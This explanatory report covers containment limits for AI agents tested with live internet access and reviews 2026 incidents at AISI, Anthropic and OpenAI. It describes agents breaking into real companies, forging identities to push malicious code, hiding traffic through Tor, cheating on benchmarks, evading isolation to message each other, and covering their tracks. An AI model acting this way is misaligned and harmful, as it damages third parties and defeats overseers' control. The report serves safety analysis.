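# Containment and deployment limits for AI systems tested with live access

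## What is a test with live access?

A test with live access is an evaluation of an AI system during which the system can affect real computers, accounts or people outside the test. In most evaluations the system cannot do this, and an examiner simply asks a model questions and grades its recorded answers. Live access became a pressing concern once examiners began to test AI agents. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

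Three disclosures in July and August 2026 each reported that agents under test had acted against people or organisations that had no part in the test. The first was a statement by OpenAI (2026), followed by Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Since then, the policy questions under debate have been how much of the outside world a test may expose, who decides, and what a failure should mean for a model's release.

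### Agents, sandboxes and cyber ranges

A language model produces text and can affect anything else only through tools, which are programs that carry out the actions specified in the text. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, includes tools that give a model a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor, web search and control of a computer desktop. A model working as an agent uses tools in a loop. It outputs a request for an action, a program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next request.

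A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which those actions take place. The model usually runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, depends on this separation. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it as the model requests them, so everything that happens inside starts with a command from outside.

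Many of the tests that raise the problem involve hacking. They usually run in a cyber range, a simulated network that imitates real systems, and a common task is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that a secret (the "flag") is on another machine on the network, and leaves it to break in and retrieve the secret by any method it finds. Ranges commonly include realistic details, so the agent cannot be sure it has left the exercise just because a target looks real.

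Evaluators often run these tests with reduced safeguards, switching off filters or refusals that protect the public product. If a model refuses to attack a server, evaluators learn little about whether it could, and a developer needs to know that before deciding what protection a release requires. AISI also wants its test conditions to match those of a capable human attacker, who can use the open internet.

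Tests with live access differ in which safeguards they remove. OpenAI tested models with reduced refusals and without the production classifiers, the automatic filters that block high-risk requests. Anthropic left out its classifiers and usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training, which the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes tests lack. Anthropic considers testing without the product safeguards safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The agent is therefore told to break into something without the safeguards that would protect outsiders from a released product, so their protection depends mostly on the containment around the test.

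### How isolation is layered

AISI's toolkit came with a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes, which AISI calls tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the agent's programs from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which external systems the sandbox can reach.

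The toolkit has three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin manages containers, which are lightweight environments that normally share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The Kubernetes plugin simulates larger environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin, for high-risk evaluations, runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, makes a similar distinction in its own platform. Under the "strict" setting in its *Isolation Levels*, a sandbox runs without special privileges and normally does not share the host's kernel. AISI's later Engineering Playbook, a guide to building an evaluation platform, states the general principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

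Strong containment on one axis does not strengthen containment on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the evaluator's own servers but leaves everyone else exposed. This was roughly the situation in AISI's July 2026 test, where virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's infrastructure. AISI found no agent that tried to break out of the sandbox, and the agents took the harmful actions through a connection that AISI itself had opened.

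### The grades of access

Network access comes in grades, and each widens what an agent could affect outside the test.

At the lowest grade of access, the sandbox has no network connection, and the agent can affect only the machines the evaluator has given it. The strictest form is an air gap, in which nothing connects the test environment to outside networks. A sandbox with no network connection is not air-gapped if the software around it still calls a model on a developer's servers, so an air gap requires a model that runs locally.

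A stored copy of the web comes next. The evaluator saves pages and files in advance, and the agent reads from the saved set. Its requests never reach the original sites and cannot change anything there, as long as the store does not fetch missing pages on demand.

Filtered downloads give an agent somewhat more access. In the test OpenAI described, the agents could install software packages only through an internally hosted proxy, a program that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. In normal operation this has little outside effect, since a registry only receives a request for a package. But the proxy is itself connected to the internet, and if it fails, the agent may move up several grades of access at once.

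An evaluator using an allowlist names the destinations an agent may reach and blocks everything else. At the strict level, METR requires exact hostnames, refuses wildcards, and prevents a task from adding its own destinations. The agent's possible effects then depend on what the listed sites let visitors do. A reference site may offer nothing to alter, whereas a code-hosting site may accept new accounts, comments and proposed changes to other people's software. METR writes that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and recommends that a person also review the agent's actions live during high-risk runs.

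Many AISI evaluations need outside services that the institute does not control, including documentation, code repositories and third-party tools, and even a harmless-looking request to one of these sends information out. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* warns that an agent could put sensitive information into such requests, either because hostile text on a page prompted it to or because its own reasoning led it to. In the paper's experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out the organisation's name and an employee's full name.

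On the open internet, the agent can reach any public address. It can probe strangers' systems for weaknesses, break into poorly protected ones, and publish files that other people's computers download automatically. One of the agents in the Anthropic incidents scanned roughly 9,000 targets. At this grade and above, outsiders' safety depends largely on how the agent behaves and on their own defences.

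The highest grade adds accounts, money or the ability to message people. The agent can then sign up for services, buy things and write to strangers, who may trust it, argue with it or act on what it tells them. The evaluator is meant to decide whether to provide these, but an agent with open internet access can obtain some of them itself. In another of the Anthropic incidents, an agent with no email address found a free provider and used its new address to open an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It also tried and failed to get money for a phone number. AISI found that an agent had created false identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving its code. An evaluator that grants open internet access should therefore assume that it has also granted accounts and messages.

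### One run from task to score

The grades describe what the sandbox can reach, but a run involves more than the sandbox. An ordinary capture-the-flag run in Inspect, for example, begins with a sample, which AISI describes as a prompt paired with a target, either an exact answer or guidance for grading. In this case, the target is the text of the flag.

Inspect first prepares the sandbox. It builds a container image or downloads one from a registry, and it copies in the task files, some of which may come from remote storage. The evaluator's software, not the agent, makes this first contact with the outside. For air-gapped machines, the evaluator can load the images beforehand.

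The container's network setting takes effect when the container starts. If the evaluator supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. AISI's *Sandboxing* warns users that a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely. Because Docker allows outbound internet access by default, an evaluator who writes a custom configuration to add a memory limit, but forgets the line that turns the network off, gives the agent internet access.

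Next, Inspect sends the prompt to the model. Unless the evaluator hosts the model, this is a second contact, with the model's provider. AISI routes its researchers' calls to providers through a layer called Connect so that it can audit them. Some providers also run tools, such as web search or code execution, on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. METR advises evaluators to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

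The model now repeatedly requests commands, which Inspect runs in the container before returning the output. If the container has network access, each command could contact an outside system. Tools are a less obvious route, because their code runs in the main evaluation process and only the work they explicitly pass to the sandbox runs inside it. AISI notes that a custom tool may therefore reach the internet even when the container has no network access. The same is true of the scorer, the code that compares the agent's answer with the target. Establishing that the whole evaluation has no network access therefore requires checking the provider's tools, the custom tools and the scorer as well as the container.

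After scoring, Inspect deletes the containers and their networks, but anything outside them remains. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting platform, to remove what its agents had left there. Each sample gets its own sandbox so that runs cannot interfere with one another, but the leftovers broke that separation when later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left in public.

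### Three ways a test becomes live

An evaluator may grant live access on purpose, as AISI did in July 2026 to let its agents download the tools they needed. No technical barrier failed. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier generations of models, and now concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Because the network is open in such a test, only a declared scope can mark the boundary, and AISI had not told the agents to leave uninvolved people alone.

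A test can also have live access by mistake. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection in place. Anthropic reports that neither company knew. The false statement in the prompt made the mistake riskier because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

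In the remaining case, a barrier exists and fails. OpenAI had restricted its agents to package downloads, but the proxy that enforced the restriction had a flaw that even its vendor did not know about. Checking the configuration would not have revealed this flaw, though it might well have revealed the problem in Anthropic's case.

The right response depends on how the system got live access. If testers granted it deliberately, they need to make a better decision about whether the test requires it. If it resulted from an error, they need to verify the setup before the run. If a barrier failed, they need a stronger one or a second one behind it. Monitoring during the run would help in all three cases.

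### Testing, training, internal use and release

Unlike training, testing measures what a model can do without changing it. The two can look alike because developers also train agents by letting them attempt tasks with tools, which raises the same questions about boundaries. After its incident, OpenAI promised stronger protections around both testing and training.

Deployment is the use of a model for actual work. AISI distinguishes between deployment inside AI companies, to trusted partners and to the public. A public product normally runs with its filters on, and its maker limits what the agent can reach to suit the customer. Anthropic does this with sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic, arranged differently for each of its three main agent products. In a test, the evaluator instead chooses the task and the access, and may have removed the filters.

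Tests can take place before or after a public release, and some tested models are not intended for release. The more capable of the OpenAI models in the July incident was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Limits that applied only at release would not have covered it.

### Who controls what

The developer holds the model and decides on its safety training, its filters, and who may use it with those filters off. It may run the test itself, as OpenAI did, or bring in an outside evaluator. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, which tests for covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as part of a growing group of outside evaluators, alongside government bodies such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An outside evaluator that works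 on its own machines, as AISI did, controls the prompt, the tools and the network. Sometimes a separate supplier builds the test environment, which splits control. For example, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular provided the machines, and neither noticed the network connection.

In this report, a third party is a person or organisation that is exposed to a test's effects but neither runs the test nor agreed to take part in it. Live access is the connection through which those effects reach the third party. The literature on evaluation uses these words differently. Hurel and colleagues call the outside evaluator a "third party", and they use "access" to mean how much of a model that evaluator may inspect, from its outputs alone ("black-box") to its internal weights and training data ("white-box").

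Third parties control only their own defences. They do not know that a test is under way, and they may not notice when it reaches them. The Anthropic models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that the company had managed to contact before publishing had detected the intrusion.

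## What have such tests done to third parties?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into companies' systems, copied private data, deleted records, used strangers' accounts and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The severity varied widely. AISI found no harm from its own case, whereas agents were inside parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Most of the published figures come from the organisations that ran the tests, because they hold the logs.

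### AISI's test on the open internet

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents acted outside the scope of the test, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July, so they were not independent failures.

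That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people install. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project as a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent put malicious code into a pull request for a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

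The agent also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, trying to get the recipients, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people. The agent also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

AISI says the most serious attempts all failed, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. Several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance. A member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it only in an isolated environment. That person and the maintainer helped contain the test, although neither was part of it.

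AISI points to the difficulty of the task, as well as the open connection and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way when it had all the instructions it needed. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

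On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the activity had started three days earlier, and the alert came only because the agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that contacted GitHub without Tor might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

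AISI told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI then began checking its older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, a search covering close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

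AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its later work suggests that the problem extends beyond Mythos 5. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the real attack. The title attributes the attack at least partly to the model itself, whereas much of the August explanation concerned how AISI had set up the test.

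### Connections left open by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs, and on 27 July it notified Irregular, which supplied the test environment, and the three organisations concerned.

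Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same real company. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, and its name matched a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact of the three incidents. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had not mentioned any deletion.

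In another run, Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not targeted. It published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. The package sent the security company's credentials to the model, which used them to enter more of that company's systems, including a database.

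In the remaining July incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it searched the internet for alternatives and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring about large incidents, but it depends on an AI model's reading of the transcripts and doesn't rule out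 smaller incidents.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic accepts that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

All four arose in evaluations built by Irregular, whose environments other AI developers also used. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that several customers' models went after the same real domain. It doesn't name the customers, and it says that every disclosure after 30 July concerned the same underlying fault. Counting each developer's disclosure as a separate victim would therefore overstate how many organisations the tests harmed. It would still be right to count the attacks separately, because different models attacked the domain at different times. In one instance, a model also strayed to another site with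 a similar name and obtained credentials posted publicly there.

Irregular had checked whether its invented name belonged to a real company, but the domain was little known and the check missed it. Irregular says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. Its customers are AI developers, however, so the statement does not cover the owner of the domain, whose production database the models entered.

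Irregular's account does not exactly match Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which fits the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July came from a different scenario. Irregular also says it gave the models the internal addresses where they would find the target, while Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. These last two statements could both be true, since telling a model where to find a target does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

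Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the incidents at the time. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security monitors also flag the legitimate ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was much larger. It happened while the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can find and exploit software security flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. On 8 July, agents got past the package proxy that was meant to keep them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks.

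On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and changed one of them. The change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

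The intrusion during OpenAI's test also exposed Hugging Face users' private data. Agents read rows from private datasets and copied some private material into public repositories. One agent took a private archive belonging to CyberGym, another security benchmark, then encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. Another agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

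OpenAI reported on 28 July that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They stored data in one account, relayed traffic through another and only read the contents of the remaining two. Agents had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI's August technical report adds that an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

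The scale became clear only when outsiders examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate through OpenAI's package server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 per cent.

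Wijk and colleagues traced the attack to a misunderstanding about scoring. About 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs may be impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that scorer worked. But OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents would have received full marks if they had submitted the flags.

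This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, given on 21 July, that its models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The later finding has better support because Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages. It also suggests that keeping the answers off a public site would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Many of the agents had stopped running by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the rest. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

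OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned agents attacking its internal systems, which was separate from the events at Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. From this, the two companies established that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI learned of its agents' role at Hugging Face a week after the intrusion there had ended.

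OpenAI had seen earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it offline. OpenAI investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

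### Effects during training

The earliest of these episodes at OpenAI happened during training. On 13 May, an agent in a training run with filtered web access could not find a file it needed, so it looked for the file on Hugging Face using a user's exposed access token, a string that works like a password. On 26 May, agents in another research workload found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent also set up a small web application on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion.

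The known effects in May were slight compared with those in July, but agents still acted through accounts without the owners' permission. The May activity took place during a training run, so the term "evaluation incidents" would leave it out, and a rule that covered only evaluations would not have applied to it. OpenAI's report also links the two periods through the research model behind most of the July attack, which had been in training while agents could still use the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as of security.

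### The cases side by side

The table gives the dates and effects that the testers have reported. Anthropic dates the earliest of its three July cases to April.

| When, and who ran it | How access arose | Who was affected | Known effect | When noticed | When the third party was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Anthropic (early Opus 4.6) | Connection left open by error | Unnamed third parties | Agent broke into their systems | August | Before Anthropic published its alignment assessment |
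| April to July 2026, Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | Connection left open by error | Company whose domain matched a fictional name | Agents took credentials and user data, and deleted records | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July |
| April to July 2026, Anthropic (Mythos 5) | Connection left open by error | Security company and operators of other systems that installed the package | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; agent entered the company's database | 24 July | Notice sent to the company 27 July |
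| April to July 2026, Anthropic (research model) | Connection left open by error | One company | Agent broke into an application, then stopped | 24 July | Notice sent 27 July |
| May 2026, OpenAI (training and other research) | Filtered web access | Hugging Face and some of its users | Agents used exposed tokens and created a repository | Staff saw related activity around 26 May | OpenAI published the episode on 26 August |
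| 8–13 July 2026, OpenAI | Barrier failed | Hugging Face and some of its users | Agents ran code on 41 workers and copied private data and code | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July |
| 8–13 July 2026, OpenAI | Barrier failed | Holders of accounts on four other services | Agents stored data, relayed traffic and read account contents | During OpenAI's review in July | Notices still going out on 28 July |
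| 25–28 July 2026, AISI | Granted on purpose | A software maintainer, other people and GitHub | Fake identities, malicious files and code; no resulting harm found | 28 July | GitHub before publication on 4 August |

By 27 July Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations its tests had affected. It has since said that it has notified all the affected parties.

In most of these cases, an agent could not complete its task within the intended limits. AISI's prompt error made the intended solution appear not to exist. Two of Anthropic's models could not reach their simulated targets, and many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. In May, agents were looking for files that OpenAI had not made available to them. This is one of the more useful patterns in the record because an evaluator can check whether a task has a solution before running it. It does not fully explain the misbehavior,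 though, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved on tasks they could have solved.

### Did the agents know the targets were real?

If an agent attacked a real company only because it mistook the company for part of a simulation, accurate instructions might have prevented the attack. If it would have attacked anyway, correcting the prompt would not be enough. The evidence differs from case to case, and Anthropic has changed its mind about what its own evidence shows.

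In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In their chain of thought, or written reasoning, the models repeatedly described real systems as simulated, in line with what the prompt had told them. Anthropic later said it should not have used this reasoning to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

Its reassessment of Mythos 5 included restarting the model from points in the original run, with the evidence edited to make the real internet easier to recognise. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

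Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions inconsistently, admitting possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. Analyses of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic concluded that the model had pursued its task recklessly and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems, but the restarted runs show that its stated belief that it was in a simulation influenced its actions less than Anthropic first supposed.

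Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, since it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions about scope might therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers restarted the run from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

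Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

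Early press coverage of the Hugging Face attack tended to suggest that the AI acted unknowingly. Fortune (2026) wrote that it "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, and joined in because they thought it would help the group's effort to cheat. The task instructions had also told them to use only one specified vulnerability. Carreira's observation could still be correct, since an agent can know that it is breaking the rules without wanting to cause damage.

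AISI's case remains the least settled. The agent invented identities to influence human reviewers and rewrote its posts when someone challenged it, which could suggest it expected real people to respond, but it could also have been playing what it took to be a scripted scenario. AISI says its analysis gives a mixed picture. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the transcripts.

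### What outsiders have checked

METR is involved in all three investigations, but only its work on OpenAI has led to a published report. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, although OpenAI supplied model use worth about $400,000 for the analysis. They could read unredacted transcripts and question staff. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators agreed to flag any important omission they were not allowed to describe.

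The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it left out the episodes in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. Because the records were so large, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents using that model had taken part. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, so their account may be too favourable to the agents. Their conclusions about motive are less certain than their count of participants, which is probably sound because they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

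They also did not examine how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems, so the figures for stolen data and affected machines come from OpenAI. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. Independent reviewers have scrutinized the agents' conduct more than its effects on third parties.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to such an inquiry. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its case, but the two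 were still working out the scope when AISI published its account in August.

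## Which risks to third parties justify limits?

The case for limiting a test is strongest when it could cause irreversible damage or harm people the tester could not have identified beforehand. Smaller, repairable harms can justify limits too, mainly because agents can cause so many of them. Tests that don't involve hacking can also be dangerous. In one case below, a model was practising ordinary tasks on web pages, and in another, the agents were told to be kind.

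### Who bears each harm, and what can be undone

| Harm | Who bears it | What people can repair | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion and exposed data | The system's owner and the people whose data it holds | Stolen passwords and keys; deleted records, if a backup exists | The secrecy of data an agent has copied |
| Deception of a person | The person deceived and everyone who relies on their judgement | A decision caught before it takes effect | Lost time and trust |
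| Harmful code that spreads | Anyone who installs it | The public copy, which a registry can remove | Whatever the code did before its removal |
| Unpaid work forced on volunteers | Maintainers and other people who answer strangers | Very little | The hours, though each loss is small |
| False reports to authorities | Investigators, the people a case concerns, and anyone wrongly suspected | The record, once someone learns it is false | The effects of acting on it |
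| Damage to shared resources | Everyone who uses the resource | The service, after a clean-up | Work that users could not do in the meantime |

After Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company during one of Anthropic's tests, the company could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could make the downloaded user data secret again. Delay makes such harm worse, because a victim who doesn't know about a breach cannot change passwords or warn users. In September 2026 OpenAI apologised after an agent hacked an Australian health data portal, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. He adds that organisations typically keep the relevant logs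 for 90 days, so the evidence can disappear before the victim learns of the breach.

Deceiving one person can endanger many others. The AISI agent's invented identities put pressure on one software maintainer, but everyone who installed the project depended on that maintainer's judgement. Harmful code can also cause damage without a chosen target. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had not identified the security company that its malicious package harmed. Testers cannot warn people they cannot identify, or ask for their permission.

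Even a failed attack takes somebody's time. The maintainer who refused the AISI agent's code had to examine it first, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, an open-source project, requires contributors to review AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to. They should also be confident that a review would be a good use of "scarce maintainer time". When an agent submits code during an unsupervised test, nobody has made that judgement.

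On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about the case. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

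The clearest damage to a shared resource occurred in May 2026 at RubyGems, the public registry for software written in Ruby. OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, and the maintainers closed the registry to new accounts for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. OpenAI said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for benign tasks and to retrieve public information, but the closure kept new developers from joining regardless of the agents' purpose.

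The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' keys. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had used this method successfully, but researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective, who traced the attack to OpenAI, could not rule it out. They understand that OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. In another case that OpenAI confirmed, agents used a little-known German wiki as their own message board, leaving about 18,000 posts (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

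### Many small contacts: the AI Village emails

The AI Village shows why testers need a rule about unwanted emails, even though a single one does almost no damage. The non-profit Sage has run this public experiment since April 2025. It gives each agent a computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat, and usually sets a new goal every week.

Sage had a warning before the December case. Over two weeks, the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of them contained errors or made-up claims. In many, the agents claimed that Heifer International had validated a tool they had built, when the charity had turned it down. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The burden on third parties stayed small because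 the agents were bad at finding real addresses, which was unlikely to last.

On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, and Sage advised the agents to pursue many different directions in parallel. The agents settled on thank-you emails and took great care to prove that each one had been sent. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reports hundreds of emails and mentions one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business. An AI model wrote that summary, which warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

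Some recipients were angry. Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received his email on Christmas Day and posted a furious public response. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop," and the developer Dan Abramov wrote back that spamming people was not kindness.

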